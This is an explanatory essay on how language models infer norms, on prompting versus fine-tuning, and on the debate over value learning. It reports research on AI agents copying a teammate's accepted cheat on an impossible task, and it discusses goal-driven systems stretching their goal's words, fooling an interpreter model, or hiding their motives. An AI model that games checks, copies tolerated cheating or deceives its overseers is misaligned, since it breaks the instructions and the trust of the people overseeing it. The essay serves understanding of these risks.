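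All four methods raised compliance, but the size of the gain depended on the model used. Messages followed the norm 69% of the time on average with Gemma 4 31B, and about 35% with GPT-5 Nano and Qwen3 8B. Infer + Edit varied most, from 6% with Qwen3 8B to 63% with Gemma 4 31B, presumably because one wrong statement of the norm spoils every message that follows. Direct Edit, which never states a norm, was the most reliable, at 61%. Putting the rule into words was a weak point here, as it had been with the "wudsy" objects.

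Some of the variation was unrelated to how hard a norm was to infer. The modules included a required tick 79% of the time but used the word "true" exactly twice only 6% of the time, and a model could know that rule and still miscount. Using Direct Edit, Qwen3 8B opened its messages with "gramblix" 62% of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" less than 2% of the time when that was the norm, although the two rules differ only in a made-up word. The instructions for the Contrastive module's editing step call for plain text with no special characters, yet about a third of the norms require a symbol or an emoji. That may be why this module never succeeded on some of them.

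### Copying habits along with the norm

Some experiments in *Reading the Room* use communities whose members have habits unrelated to the norm. For example, the norm might be to include a smiley face, but one member also writes everything in lower case and another often uses exclamation marks. Nobody enforces these habits, so a newcomer who understands the norm can ignore them. Wynn and colleagues measured how often the newcomer copied at least one of these habits.

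The modules that followed the norm best also copied the most habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. In one case, the norm was to include a lightning bolt. The Theory of Mind module correctly identified this norm, but the rule it wrote also required a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish", and assigned a function to each. Modules that take sanctions into account copied habits somewhat less than the others.

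Copying everything is sensible if it has no downside, since an extra star does no harm and the lightning bolt gets the newcomer into the conversation. To give copying a downside, the researchers limited messages to 200 words, told both the newcomer and the module about the limit, and gave the other members long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet or with a run of alliterative sentences from A to Z. A selective learner would drop the sonnet and keep the norm, but accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply. With Gemma 4 31B, the best of the models, each fell by more than half.

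Wynn and colleagues take this as proof that the models were only imitating. It is good evidence of poor selection, but two details weaken it. Direct Edit's instructions are to match the patterns in the transcripts, so a module that reproduces a member's star is doing what the researchers asked. Also, several of the laborious habits, such as setting out the reasoning in twelve numbered steps, look like good ways to answer a hard question, and a model might copy them for that reason whether or not it treats them as norms.

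The comparison with people is also less clear than Wynn and colleagues make it, because people can copy selectively but often don't. They cite experiments in which children copied pointless actions less when copying had a cost. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* likewise describes children as highly selective imitators. But *Social Learning in the Real-World* found that children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment copied irrelevant actions almost indiscriminately. *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* notes that adults copy such actions more faithfully than preschool children do.

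Li and colleagues appear to contradict the finding about models. They took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had already mastered and gave all the other characters in the café an irrelevant habit, either leaving by the same door or pausing after each step. GPT-5.6 Sol kept a perfect score on six of the eight. The researchers conclude that its success does not come from simple imitation.

| | Distractor test in *NormGym* | *Reading the Room* |
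|---|---|---|
| Model inferring the norm | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5 Nano, Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 31B |
| Irrelevant behaviour | One habit, common to all the others | Different habits of individual members |
| Sanction | A cross on the offender at the moment of violation | No reply to the newcomer's message |
| Norms | Eight that the model had already solved | Drawn from the list of 48 |
| What the score counts | Goals reached without a violation | Messages that copy a habit |

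The last row removes most of the conflict. A newcomer in the café that paused after every step, like everyone else, would still get a perfect score if it obeyed the norm and reached its goals in time. The score measures whether the distractor kept the model from following the norm, but not whether the model copied the distractor. Where the distractor was a shared exit, the newcomer's task already specified which door to use, so it was directly instructed not to follow the crowd. In principle, the same model could score perfectly in the café and copy every habit in the debate.

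Choosing norms that the model had already solved also made the test easier. These were presumably the norms whose sanctions it found clearest, and none came from the queueing family, where GPT-5.6 Sol was weakest. The café was harder in one respect, because a habit that everybody shares looks more like a norm than one member's fondness for stars does. Despite the easier choice of norms, GPT-5.6 Sol's score dropped on both norms that forbade using a door. On one of them, it interpreted the others' pauses as a rule about queueing and right of way.

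*NormGym* gives further evidence that strong models add rules of their own. When Li and colleagues split Claude Opus 5's final guesses into separate rules, 43% were spurious, in that neither the norm nor the task implied them. For one queueing norm, the model described the queue correctly, then added a compulsory exit route and several areas to stay out of. It still had the highest joint success of the models. Like the apple-gathering learner, it had added imaginary norms, and these did no harm as long as they didn't get in its way.

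The difference in models probably also matters. GPT-5.6 Sol is far stronger than any model used in the normative modules, and Gemma 4 31B was better than its smaller rivals at following norms but no less likely to copy habits. To separate the effect of the model from that of the task, someone would have to put GPT-5.6 Sol into the debate, tell it that a norm exists, and count the habits it copies. Neither study includes GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4. Astra and Fable do well on ARC-AGI-3, where a player also has to discover rules by acting, so they may be better at learning the norms of a new community. But those games have no other players to watch, and the models tested in the café were weakest at learning from others.

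### When a community accepts what its rules forbid

In both studies, the community punished exactly what the researchers wanted the newcomer to avoid. Real communities sometimes tolerate what their written rules forbid, and a newcomer who learns from their reactions will learn that it is tolerated. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with teams of AI agents. The agents' task was impossible to complete honestly, and their instructions told them to report the problem and forbade cheating.

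Agents that worked alone rarely cheated. But when the team's shared record contained a teammate's cheat that an automatic check had accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work. The agents seem to have learned an unwritten standard from the accepted cheat, one that contradicted the written standard.

This could be because an accepted cheat shows that the group permits cheating, or because it shows how to cheat. To separate these explanations, Vaid changed only whether the record marked the cheat as accepted or rejected. Agents copied it far more often when it was marked as accepted, so permission matters. But most agents copied it even when it was marked as rejected, which suggests that many were simply following a method that worked.

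The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Most of Vaid's experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, whatever its teammates had done. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), a message from a cheating peer raised the average rate of cheating by only about three percentage points, because some models cheated nearly every time and others never did. A model whose behaviour was less fixed cheated much more after a message from a cheating peer and much less after one from an honest peer. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) also reports large shifts in both directions when agents learn what others did and whether those others were fined.

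Other agents' conduct had a lot of influence here and little in the café, perhaps because of how the newcomer can use it. When a teammate's cheat is accepted, an agent stuck on the same problem can simply copy it. An unpunished step across the café gives a model nothing useful to copy, and helps only if the model compares the step with its current belief and sees that the belief must be wrong. If this is right, current models are much better at adopting what others do than at reasoning from it, which would also fit the copied stars and sonnets.

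A forum's written rules and its practice can conflict in the same way. Suppose the bicycle forum publishes a rule against advertising, but the moderator leaves up a popular member's advertisements for years. A newcomer who then posts an advertisement has reasonably predicted from her past decisions that she will allow it. Whether they have learned her standard depends on why she left the others up. She may regard that member as an exception, or she may have meant to remove the advertisements but not done so yet.

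## How prompting with examples differs from training on labelled data

The bicycle moderator has been removing posts for years, so she has thousands of past decisions. She can put a few of them in a prompt or have a developer fine-tune a model on all of them. The two resulting assistants may disagree about a new post, and she would have to correct them in different ways.

### What changes, and for how long

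If θ stands for all of a model's weights, an assistant that reads her examples predicts with

p(label | examples, new post; θ)

Swapping one example for another changes the prediction but leaves θ alone. Fine-tuning takes the examples out of the prompt and uses them to change θ. For each past decision, the procedure computes a loss, −log p(label | post; θ), which is 0.69 if the model gave her actual label a probability of 50% and 0.11 if it gave 90%. It then takes a small step that lowers the loss:

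new θ = θ − η × (gradient of the loss)

where η sets the size of the step. After many such steps, often including several passes through the whole record, the assistant needs to read only the new post.

| | Examples in the prompt | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The text the model reads | The model's weights |
| Labels needed | A few to a few hundred | Usually hundreds or thousands |
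| Influence of the prior | Strong | Weaker as training goes on |
| How long the effect lasts | As long as the examples are in the prompt | Until someone retrains the model or restores the old weights |
| How to inspect it | Read the examples, or remove one and run the model again | Read the training data and test the model |
| How to correct it | Edit the prompt | Correct the labels and retrain |

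More labels settle the case of the longtime member only if some of them cover links without selling, or selling without links. A long record is more likely to include a few links posted by ordinary members, and fine-tuning can use all of them.

A prompt is easier to inspect than a fine-tuned model's training, though reading the twelve examples doesn't show which rule the model has inferred from them. The moderator can delete one example of a removed post from the prompt and see in seconds whether the model's decision on the new post changes. She would have to retrain a fine-tuned model without that example to learn the same thing.

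The prior matters less after fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) taught invented languages, made of strings of digits, to 18 open models with up to 13 billion weights. They supplied the same strings either in the prompt or through fine-tuning. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher probability to a valid string than to one with a single mistake, so guessing scores 0.5. With enough training strings, such as 512, every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, the averages for model families ranged from 0.59 to 0.78. Fine-tuning also usually did better when both methods used the same number of strings, although prompting came close in three of the models.

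When the researchers kept the grammar the same but replaced the digits with fragments of text that the models had hardly ever seen, performance fell most with prompting. Prompting therefore depended more than fine-tuning on what a model had already learned.

Fine-tuning lost its advantage when Ghosh and colleagues tested the models on languages with slightly altered grammars. The two methods performed equally well, and both did well only on the language closest to the original. Fine-tuning did carry over better than prompting on an ordinary English dataset, which the researchers attribute partly to the models having seen that dataset before. If the invented languages are the better guide, the moderator's thousands of decisions would help most with posts like those she has already judged.

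The effects of fine-tuning are also hard to reverse from the prompt. Berczi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, report that five to ten harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life, given as first-person answers in a prompt, led Llama 3.3 70B to identify itself as Hitler and answer unrelated questions worse. They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on facts of this kind, then tried to undo the change with ordinary assistant answers in the prompt. This reversed 68% of the decline in the model's behaviour on unrelated questions after two passes of training, but 14% after five. A moderator who fine-tunes a model and later changes her mind about members' links may similarly find that a few new decisions in the prompt are not enough to undo the training.

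### Rules and resemblance

Suppose the moderator has kept members' posts with and without shop links, and removed sellers' posts that contain links. A seller now writes a post without a link. A model that has learned the simplest rule, "remove posts by sellers", will remove it. A model that judges by resemblance could keep or remove it, because the post is by a seller, like the removed posts, but has no link, like some of the kept ones.

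In *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights*, Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) used this design with abstract patterns instead of posts. They trained small transformers, the kind of network language models use, from scratch. When the labelled patterns were part of the training, so that the information was in the weights, the models always followed the simplest rule. When the patterns were in the prompt, the models chose each label about equally often, as they would if they were judging by resemblance.

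Language models fell between these extremes. Chan and colleagues gave a model with 70 billion weights a version of the task that used words for shapes and colours. It followed the rule partly but inconsistently, while a model with 1 billion weights judged almost entirely by resemblance. The researchers suggest that large models learn to follow rules from the regularities of language. In support of this, a small model trained on sequences that required rules then used rules when given new examples in its prompt. So whether prompting with examples differs in this way from training on them depends on how developers trained the model.

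The experiment used language models without fine-tuning them, so it leaves open whether fine-tuning on forum posts would produce a rule. The simplest rule is not always right, either. "Remove posts that are by sellers and contain links" also fits every decision in the example, and it would keep the seller's new post.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) appears at first to show the opposite, that fine-tuning gives narrower results. The researchers gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. One set linked fictional celebrities to descriptions, always with the name first. When given a description and asked for the name, the fine-tuned model was almost never right, because it tended to choose names it had been trained to produce in that position. With the facts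 in its prompt, the model was right nearly every time. Prompting also did much better on simple syllogisms, such as working out from "all glon are yomp" and "all troff are glon" that all troff are yomp.

Chan and colleagues tested which feature a model uses to choose a label, while Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a model can use a fact in a form it has not seen. A fine-tuned model could follow a simple rule for removing posts and still be unable to identify which members the rule affects.

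Prompting had a smaller advantage in a richer invented world, with 110 categories of animals and objects described in 2,200 short articles. The advantage nearly vanished for categories when the articles said only which larger category they belonged to. The moderator's assistant would be in a similar position with a new kind of post.

Lampinen and colleagues also improved fine-tuning by having a model read the facts in a prompt and write out what followed from them, then adding these inferences to the training data. Fine-tuning then did about as well as prompting, and in many cases better. The main experiments used a single model and mostly nonsense words, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But a developer could do the same for the forum by having a model write out what the moderator's decisions imply before training on them. If the model inferred the wrong rule, training would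 reinforce the mistake.

### Connecting the Dots

Fine-tuning sometimes teaches a model a fact that none of the training examples contains. In one experiment in *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the training data gave distances between known cities and a place called "City 50337", such as 2,300 km from Istanbul and 9,000 km from Seoul. Locating the city usually takes three distances, because two leave two possible points. But each training example gave only one distance, and the model never saw two examples together.

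After training GPT-3.5, the researchers asked it what City 50337 was. It could often answer that the city was Paris, and could also name the country and a typical food. The prompt contained no distances, and the model did not write out any reasoning.

In another experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on inputs and outputs of 19 hidden mathematical functions, such as dividing by three and rounding down, each with a meaningless name. The table shows the average probability that the fine-tuned model gave to correct answers. The baseline is how often the same answer came up when the researchers asked about a different function.

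| Task | Fine-tuned model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Write the function's definition | 43% | 3% |
| Choose its description from a list | 74% | 20% |
| Find an input that gives a stated output | 60% | 11% |
| Apply it together with another function | 23% | 8% |

The training data contained no definitions, so GPT-3.5 must have combined many separate examples into something it could state. GPT-3 could not do this after fine-tuning on the string rules in ArticulateRules. GPT-3.5 may have succeeded partly because it is a newer model. It may also help that the hidden item has a name, such as "City 50337", to which the model can attach what it learns. But a name isn't essential, because GPT-3.5 also beat the baseline when the data came from an unnamed mixture of two functions.

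Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the same examples in GPT-3.5's prompt. The prompted model did worse than the fine-tuned one on all five tasks, and essentially failed to identify cities or biased coins. The comparison was not meant to be even. Fine-tuning used up to 32,000 relevant examples, the researchers chose tasks to show what fine-tuning could do, and they did not let the prompted model reason in writing. A current model could probably work out the city from a few distances if it were allowed to reason first.

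The researchers worry that developers might remove a dangerous fact from a model's training data, only for the model to piece it together from scattered hints. The same ability could be useful to the moderator. A model fine-tuned on thousands of separate removals might be able to describe what her forum forbids, though no post ever contained the rule. She could not rely on this, since the model failed to learn some of the functions even in these tidy experiments.

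### Prompts with hundreds of examples

Early models could read only a few pages of text at once, so a prompt had room for perhaps a dozen posts. Newer models can read hundreds of posts, so the moderator might hope to get the benefits of fine-tuning from a prompt alone.

How much extra examples help depends on the task. In *Seeing the Unseen*, Wu, Guo and Mi (2026) used small open models to find advertisements for drugs, gambling, forged documents and other illicit goods, giving them up to 128 examples in the prompt. The models stopped getting better at deciding whether a text was illicit after about 16 to 32 examples, but were still getting better at sorting texts into 13 categories at 128. With a well-chosen prompt, they performed almost as well as fine-tuned models while using 22 times fewer labels.

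The models could do this partly because they had already learned what illicit advertising looks like. When Wu and colleagues replaced the label names with meaningless ones, the share of harmless texts that the models flagged rose from 8% to 42%. When the researchers left all examples of one category out of the prompt, performance fell by less than 6% for more than half of the categories. A forum that forbids familiar kinds of content can expect a similar reduction in the labels it needs, but one with unusual rules probably can't.

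A language model's general knowledge gives it little help with tables of numbers. *MachineLearningLM* (2025) compares a Qwen language model with a random forest, a standard statistical method that combines many decision trees. On one dataset, both were right about 60% of the time with 8 examples. With 512, the random forest reached 91% and Qwen was still at 60%. A version of Qwen further trained on tasks of this kind went from 56% to 84%, so the weakness came from the original model's training, not from prompting itself.

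Adding examples to a prompt can even make a model perform worse. *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025) reports that three examples in a prompt matched fine-tuning on 5,000, but performance dropped sharply once a prompt had more than 900. With fine-tuning, performance kept improving as the data grew. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) notes that useful examples can get lost among irrelevant ones in long prompts, especially for smaller models. None of these results comes from the strongest current models, which may handle long prompts much better.

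An alternative to a longer prompt is to have software pick the past decisions most similar to each new post. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work that found large gains from this. But for the longtime member's answer, the software would probably pick the sellers' posts, because they contain the same kind of link. The prompt would then be full of removals, which would suggest the wrong decision if the moderator objects only to advertising.

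### Categories that are hard to define

Researchers have compared prompted and fine-tuned models on many categories that people recognise more easily than they can define. In most of these comparisons, the prompted model gets a description of the category but no labelled examples, while the fine-tuned model gets hundreds or thousands of examples. These comparisons therefore measure what labels add to a description, and provide less evidence about the best way to use the labels.

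Training on labelled data helped a great deal with classifying political texts. *Fine-Tuned ‘Small’ LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models* (Bucher and Martini, 2024) compared small fine-tuned models with GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were prompted with descriptions only. In judging whether newspaper articles were positive about the American economy, the best fine-tuned models were right 92% of the time and GPT-4 87%. In judging whether tweets supported a Supreme Court nominee, the best fine-tuned model was right 94% of the time and Claude 3 Opus 61%, where guessing would score about 50%.

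The gap was even wider when the models had to sort political parties' positions on the European Union into neutral, moderately opposed and strongly opposed. A fine-tuned model was right 92% of the time and GPT-4 only 38%. A program that always answered "moderately opposed" would have scored 83%. The description didn't specify where moderate opposition begins, and GPT-4 evidently drew the lines in different places from the people who coded the texts. A model can learn from labels both where those lines are and how common each category is.

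In this paper, the three large models scored between 15% and 20% at judging whether a German political text expressed anger, when tossing a coin would have scored 50%. Giving the opposite answer each time would have scored at least 80%, so the answers or the labels were probably reversed.

Bucher and Martini found that 200 to 500 labels were usually enough for fine-tuning. The moderator could need fewer with a method that takes less computing and doesn't change the language model's weights. In *Improving text classification*, Buckmann and Hill (2025) fed sentences to the small model Llama 2 7B, recorded 4,096 numbers from its last layer for each one, and trained a simple statistical classifier on those numbers. With enough labels, the classifier beat GPT-4 prompted without examples on all but four of 17 tasks, and on most of them 60 to 75 labels per category were enough. One exception was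 judging whether a central bank's statements leaned towards tighter or looser policy. The labellers had followed a detailed guide covering eight subjects. The classifier was right 63% of the time after training on 400 labels, while GPT-4 was right 67% of the time.

Written instructions can also work better than thousands of labels. In *Large Language Models in the Workplace*, Clavié, Ciceu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned DeBERTa on 7,000 labelled job adverts to find those suitable for recent graduates, and gave GPT-3.5 written instructions for the same task. Because missing a suitable job does the most harm, they first compared the models when each found at least 95% of the suitable adverts. Of the adverts GPT-3.5 selected, 86.9% were suitable, compared with 79.7% for DeBERTa. When the models had to find only 85% of the suitable adverts, DeBERTa did better, with 89.0% of its selections suitable.

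GPT-3.5 probably did well because career advice is common on the internet, and because Clavié and colleagues spent a lot of effort on the instructions, which included notes on the model's usual errors. They also made the task easier by keeping only the adverts on which the human annotators agreed, which left out many of those that make the category hard to define.

Conspiracy theories were much harder to describe. In *Definitions Matter* (2023), Peskine, Korenčić and colleagues tested models on tweets about nine Covid-19 conspiracy theories, using a scale on which 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given only a theory's name, GPT-3.5 scored 0.40. The researchers then withheld the name and had it write a definition from 25 tweets that mentioned the theory and 25 that did not. It scored 0.44 with its own definitions and 0.52 with definitions written by people. A group of fine-tuned models scored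 0.78.

All of these methods found between 82% and 85% of the relevant tweets, but they differed in how many irrelevant ones they also flagged. Even with the human definitions, fewer than half of the tweets GPT-3.5 flagged belonged to the theory in question, compared with 78% for the fine-tuned models. The definitions conveyed what each theory was about but did not make its limits clear. Some of the model's own definitions did beat the human ones, so the choice of tweets matters. The researchers did not test how well GPT-3.5 would have done with the 50 tweets in its prompt.

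Human coders usually get a codebook with definitions and examples. Çelebi and Penczynski (2025), in *Using LLMs for Classification of Text Messages from Experiments*, gave such codebooks, with and without the examples, to a 2023 version of GPT-4 and had it classify messages that people had sent each other in economic experiments. One task was to tell whether a participant in a group chat had made a promise. GPT-4 agreed with the human coders 69% of the time using the definitions alone, and 83% when the prompt also included 11 sample chats. On two tasks about how many steps ahead a person was thinking, examples raised agreement by four and five percentage points.

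Reasoning in writing made little difference without examples. With examples, it raised agreement on one of the strategic tasks from 84% to 91% but did not help on the more complicated one. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, sometimes did worse with examples than without.

### Categories that belong to one person

Few people will label thousands of cases to fine-tune a model on a personal category. In *BYOC* ("Build Your Own Classifier"), Bohra, Verkes and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to sort their emails into important and unimportant. Each person labelled ten emails to build a classifier and answered a language model's questions about them. The model used the labels and answers to write a description of each category. GPT-4 then sorted ten other emails per person.

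| What the classifier used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The person's own description | 67% |
| The same, with long emails summarised | 71% |
| The same, plus labelled emails | 75% |
| The same, plus explanations and answers to questions | 77% |
| One small model, fine-tuned on all 300 labelled emails | 78% |
| Descriptions the person and the model wrote together | 90% |

About 64% of the emails were unimportant, so using people's own descriptions worked hardly better than calling every email unimportant. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than examples in a prompt, but it learned a single standard for 30 people who disagreed about what matters. The best method also gave the model more than labels. If a person says that all appointments are important, for example, the model doesn't have to infer that rule.

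The 90% figure may be slightly too high. People labelled the test emails after they had answered the questions and helped to write the descriptions. That work could have changed which emails they considered important, just as grading changed the criteria of the software practitioners described earlier. Their labels would then fit the new descriptions better than their old habits. The moderator may not mind this if she prefers the new standard.

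### Moral judgements as labels

The best-known attempts to teach models moral judgement relied on fine-tuning. In 2020, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the ETHICS dataset, with more than 130,000 labelled examples about justice, duty, virtue, well-being and everyday morality. In the everyday morality task, a model reads a short account and decides whether the narrator did something clearly wrong. After fine-tuning, RoBERTa, a small language model, got about 90% of ordinary test cases right, but only about 63% of a harder set. This drop was partly due to the researchers filtering out cases that similar models found easy from the harder set. GPT-3, with a few examples in its prompt, scored about 73% on the ordinary cases and 66% on the harder set, so it matched the annotators less often than RoBERTa on ordinary cases, but its accuracy fell less on the harder ones.

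Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2021, was a larger attempt. Its developers fine-tuned a language model on 1.7 million moral judgements, most of them about everyday situations, and put it on a website where anyone could type in an action and get a verdict. In the developers' own tests, people agreed with about 92% of its verdicts. It also judged some combinations of action and circumstance well. For example, it accepted mowing the lawn at night if there are no neighbours.

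Visitors to the website soon found worse cases. Delphi approved of committing genocide "if it makes everybody happy". The training data presumably contained many harmless acts that made people happy and few atrocities that did, so a cheerful phrase was usually good evidence that an act was fine. The moderator has the same problem with links and selling, although her prompt has twelve labels and Delphi had 1.7 million. The developers later corrected some of the failures with more training.

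RoBERTa and Delphi are old and weak by current standards, and a 2026 chatbot would not approve of genocide because the question included a cheerful phrase. But the 92% score was accurate for the cases the developers had tested. It did not reveal the failures because nobody had thought to include such cases.

### When the labels are wrong

Prompting and fine-tuning both treat the labels as correct, including those the moderator would take back. Random mistakes do less damage when there are many labels. If she clicks the wrong button once in fifty posts, fine-tuning on thousands of her decisions will mostly average out the errors. In a prompt with twelve examples, one mistake is a twelfth of the evidence, and it has more influence if it comes last.

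Averaging does not correct consistent mistakes. If she has always been harder on posts in clumsy English, training on more of her labels teaches the model to do the same. A prompted model may not pick up this habit, because its prior is that grammar is no reason to remove a post. But relying on its prior would also make it slow to learn an unusual standard that she does hold, and the labels don't show whether a pattern is a mistake or part of her standard.

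Using several labellers reveals some mistakes. The people who labelled the conspiracy tweets worked from written definitions and discussed them regularly, yet at least one of them disagreed with the others on more than half of the tweets. Training on the majority's verdict gives the model a definite answer for each tweet and hides the disagreement. The bicycle forum has only one moderator, so she can disagree only with her own earlier decisions, and she has to notice the conflict herself. If she realises that she removed a harmless post at two in the morning, she can delete that example from a prompt at once, but a fine-tuned model would have to be retrained.

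## The dispute over whether this is a model of value learning

People who hope to teach human values to AI systems are interested in how a bicycle forum deletes posts mainly as a small version of their own problem, and they disagree about how well it represents that problem. Some think language models have already removed much of the difficulty. Others think recognising what people approve of was never the difficult part, so success at sorting posts is weak evidence about the rest of the problem.

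### Pointing to a concept the model already has

Optimists emphasize what a language model has learned before it sees the examples. A learner that knew nothing about people would need a vast number of examples to work out what they care about, but a language model has already been trained on what millions of people wrote about their hopes, quarrels and regrets. If it already has a concept of advertising or kindness, a few examples only have to show which concept somebody means.

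A theorem by Stuart Armstrong and Mindermann implies that nobody can infer a person's goals from behaviour without normative assumptions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, had questioned whether this mattered in practice. When Garry Kasparov won a game against the chess computer Deep Blue in 1997, Russell argued, it would be ridiculous to suppose that he was trying to lose and won by accident. In *Large language models can provide “normative assumptions” for learning human preferences*, Armstrong agrees about Kasparov. But he describes playing chess against his young daughter and trying to lose without making it obvious, then failing because she missed the trick he had left for her. Someone who saw only the moves could misread either game. It helps to know that $700,000 in prize money is worth winning and 700,000 Monopoly dollars are not, which an observer can't learn from the banknotes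 alone.

Armstrong then gave GPT-3 two short stories in which Kasparov moves his queen to an inferior square. In one, he is playing Deep Blue for $700,000, and in the other, he is playing his young daughter, whom he wants to encourage. GPT-3 answered that Kasparov definitely wanted to win the first game, but probably cared more about his daughter's enjoyment in the second. Armstrong concludes that language models have absorbed enough descriptions of human assumptions to supply what is missing according to the theorem.

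The test is weak, since the second story nearly gives the motive away. A reader who repeated it got the same answers from text-davinci-003 but useless ones from the original davinci model, which OpenAI had not trained with human feedback. So training on human text may not have been enough for a model to use the assumptions. But current models would pass much harder versions, and the idea helps with a problem in the moderator example. Text about tired, irritable people provides a reason, beyond her record, for a model to treat the removal at two in the morning as a lapse.

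Armstrong cautions that the model works with descriptions, so a system that relies on it must use "human" and "flourishing" to mean what people mean by them. Armstrong also notes that nobody has defined those words for every future situation. Some readers thought the first caveat unnecessary, because text reflects the world closely enough for a capable model to know what its words refer to. One reply was that a system whose goals are stated in words has an incentive to stretch those words, since "ensure human flourishing" is much easier to achieve if "flourishing" can come to mean something else. Having a separate model interpret the words may not help, because the system pursuing the goal could learn to fool the interpreter.

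In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) drew a larger conclusion from GPT-4. He was answering a fear that he associates with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded. In Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a machine called the Outcome Pump grants wishes exactly as specified. A user who wishes for his mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building hasn't specified that he wants her alive and unhurt. The machine has an emergency button for regretted wishes, but a flaming beam can kill the user before he reaches it, and that outcome still satisfies the specification.

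Barnett distinguishes understanding human values from giving people a function they can consult about those values. A system that merely understands them could lie or stay silent. He argues that GPT-4 openly gives reasonable answers to ethical questions, so people can ask it about an outcome and get roughly an ordinary person's judgement. He thinks MIRI's researchers expected even this to be hard. In 2016, Nate Soares of MIRI wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Soares also described Mickey Mouse's enchanted broom as a fairly realistic depiction of AI, because it floods the room when Mickey wants it to fill a cauldron.

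Barnett's point, as he later restated it, is that the old stories featured systems that followed a flawed goal to a literal extreme, whereas language models usually do what their users meant. That is true of chatbots in ordinary use. The moderator can tell a model to "keep the forum friendly" without fearing that it will ban everyone who has ever disagreed. Many readers thought Barnett was claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI thought an AI would be unable to understand them. He claims neither, and a year later he blamed his own careless wording for the misreading.

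### Knowing a standard and being moved by it

Yudkowsky replied that Barnett had misidentified the difficulty. He said he had never doubted that a superintelligence could predict which outcomes people would approve of. The complexity of human values mattered to his argument because developers have to make those values a system's goals, when they have no reliable way to give it even a simple goal. He compared good predictions to good ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine. The machine might need them, but improving them gives no reason to expect it to work.

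Other critics made the objection by comparing program lengths. Barnett's proposal amounts to a very short program that asks GPT what is good. A program that dials a random telephone number and asks whoever answers is just as short, and nobody thinks it would make a powerful AI safe. Barnett's defenders replied that a stranger on the telephone would be slow and lack context, whereas a language model built into the system could follow all of the system's reasoning. The model would therefore give much better advice than the stranger, but a system that receives excellent advice can still have other aims.

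A related argument uses the prior over goals. Suppose training favours goals with short descriptions, so that each extra bit of description halves a goal's prior weight. The numbers in this table are invented.

| What the system knows | Length of "help people" | Length of "get high ratings from people" | Prior odds against helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 1,010 bits | 1,000 bits | 1,024 to 1 |
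| A great deal about people | 30 bits | 20 bits | 1,024 to 1 |

Knowledge about people makes both goals much shorter to describe, because the system can refer to concepts it already has. But the odds of it adopting one goal over the other depend on the difference in length between the two descriptions, which stays the same if knowledge shortens both by the same amount. If both goals also lead to equally good behaviour in training, training cannot change those odds. Nobody has measured these lengths, and knowledge could shorten one description more than the other. Still, the argument explains how a model could get much better at moral questions without becoming more likely to adopt moral goals.

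Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, expects that human concepts are more likely to shape a model's motivations if the model learns them early, though he grants that a model can have a concept without being moved by it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with natural selection, which favored humans who spread their genes but produced humans who use contraception. Carlsmith replies in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that selection could not have aimed human motives directly at genetic fitness, because until recently no human had that concept. Language models, by contrast, acquire concepts such as honesty and helpfulness before developers start shaping their conduct.

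In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett allows that GPT-4 might only predict human morality, or lie about its motives, but finds it more plausible that good behaviour generalises in a natural way. Others ask what evidence could show that a model only predicts human morality and does not prefer it. This is a fair question for Yudkowsky's side, but Barnett's side faces a similar one, because ordinary good behaviour is consistent with both accounts. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the AI safety community has no standard argument for its critics to answer.

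John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, distinguished prediction from helpfulness in a different way in 2020. GPT-3, then new, had learned to continue human writing, so to get something useful from it, a user had to write a prompt that people would probably have continued with the thing the user wanted. Wentworth regarded this as the alignment problem in miniature, and examples as a rather primitive solution. A few solved sums in the prompt make another solved sum the likely continuation. But most human writing that claims to contain a design for a cheap fusion generator is by cranks, so an excellent predictor asked for such a design might well produce another like theirs.

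On the bicycle forum, the likeliest continuation of the moderator's record includes her mistakes, so a better predictor would repeat them more reliably.

Wentworth's critics answered that developers routinely adapt a network's knowledge to a new task with a little more training, so picking out knowledge inside a model cannot be so hard. He replied that "human values" is a more abstract concept than "dog" and requires some account of people wanting things. A model could predict people well from lower-level patterns without using any such concept. The argument about prompts is also dated, because developers now train models to follow instructions and solve problems as well as to imitate text.

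Some researchers find that change more worrying than reassuring. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) attributes the helpfulness of current models mainly to imitation, in which a model directly copies the human behaviour it observes. It predicts that future systems will get their behaviour from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns whatever earns reward, and will treat people as one more mechanism to exploit. If so, how current models behave is poor evidence of how their successors will behave. Reinforcement learning is already used in training current models, so this prediction should become easier to test.

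### What counts as generalising well

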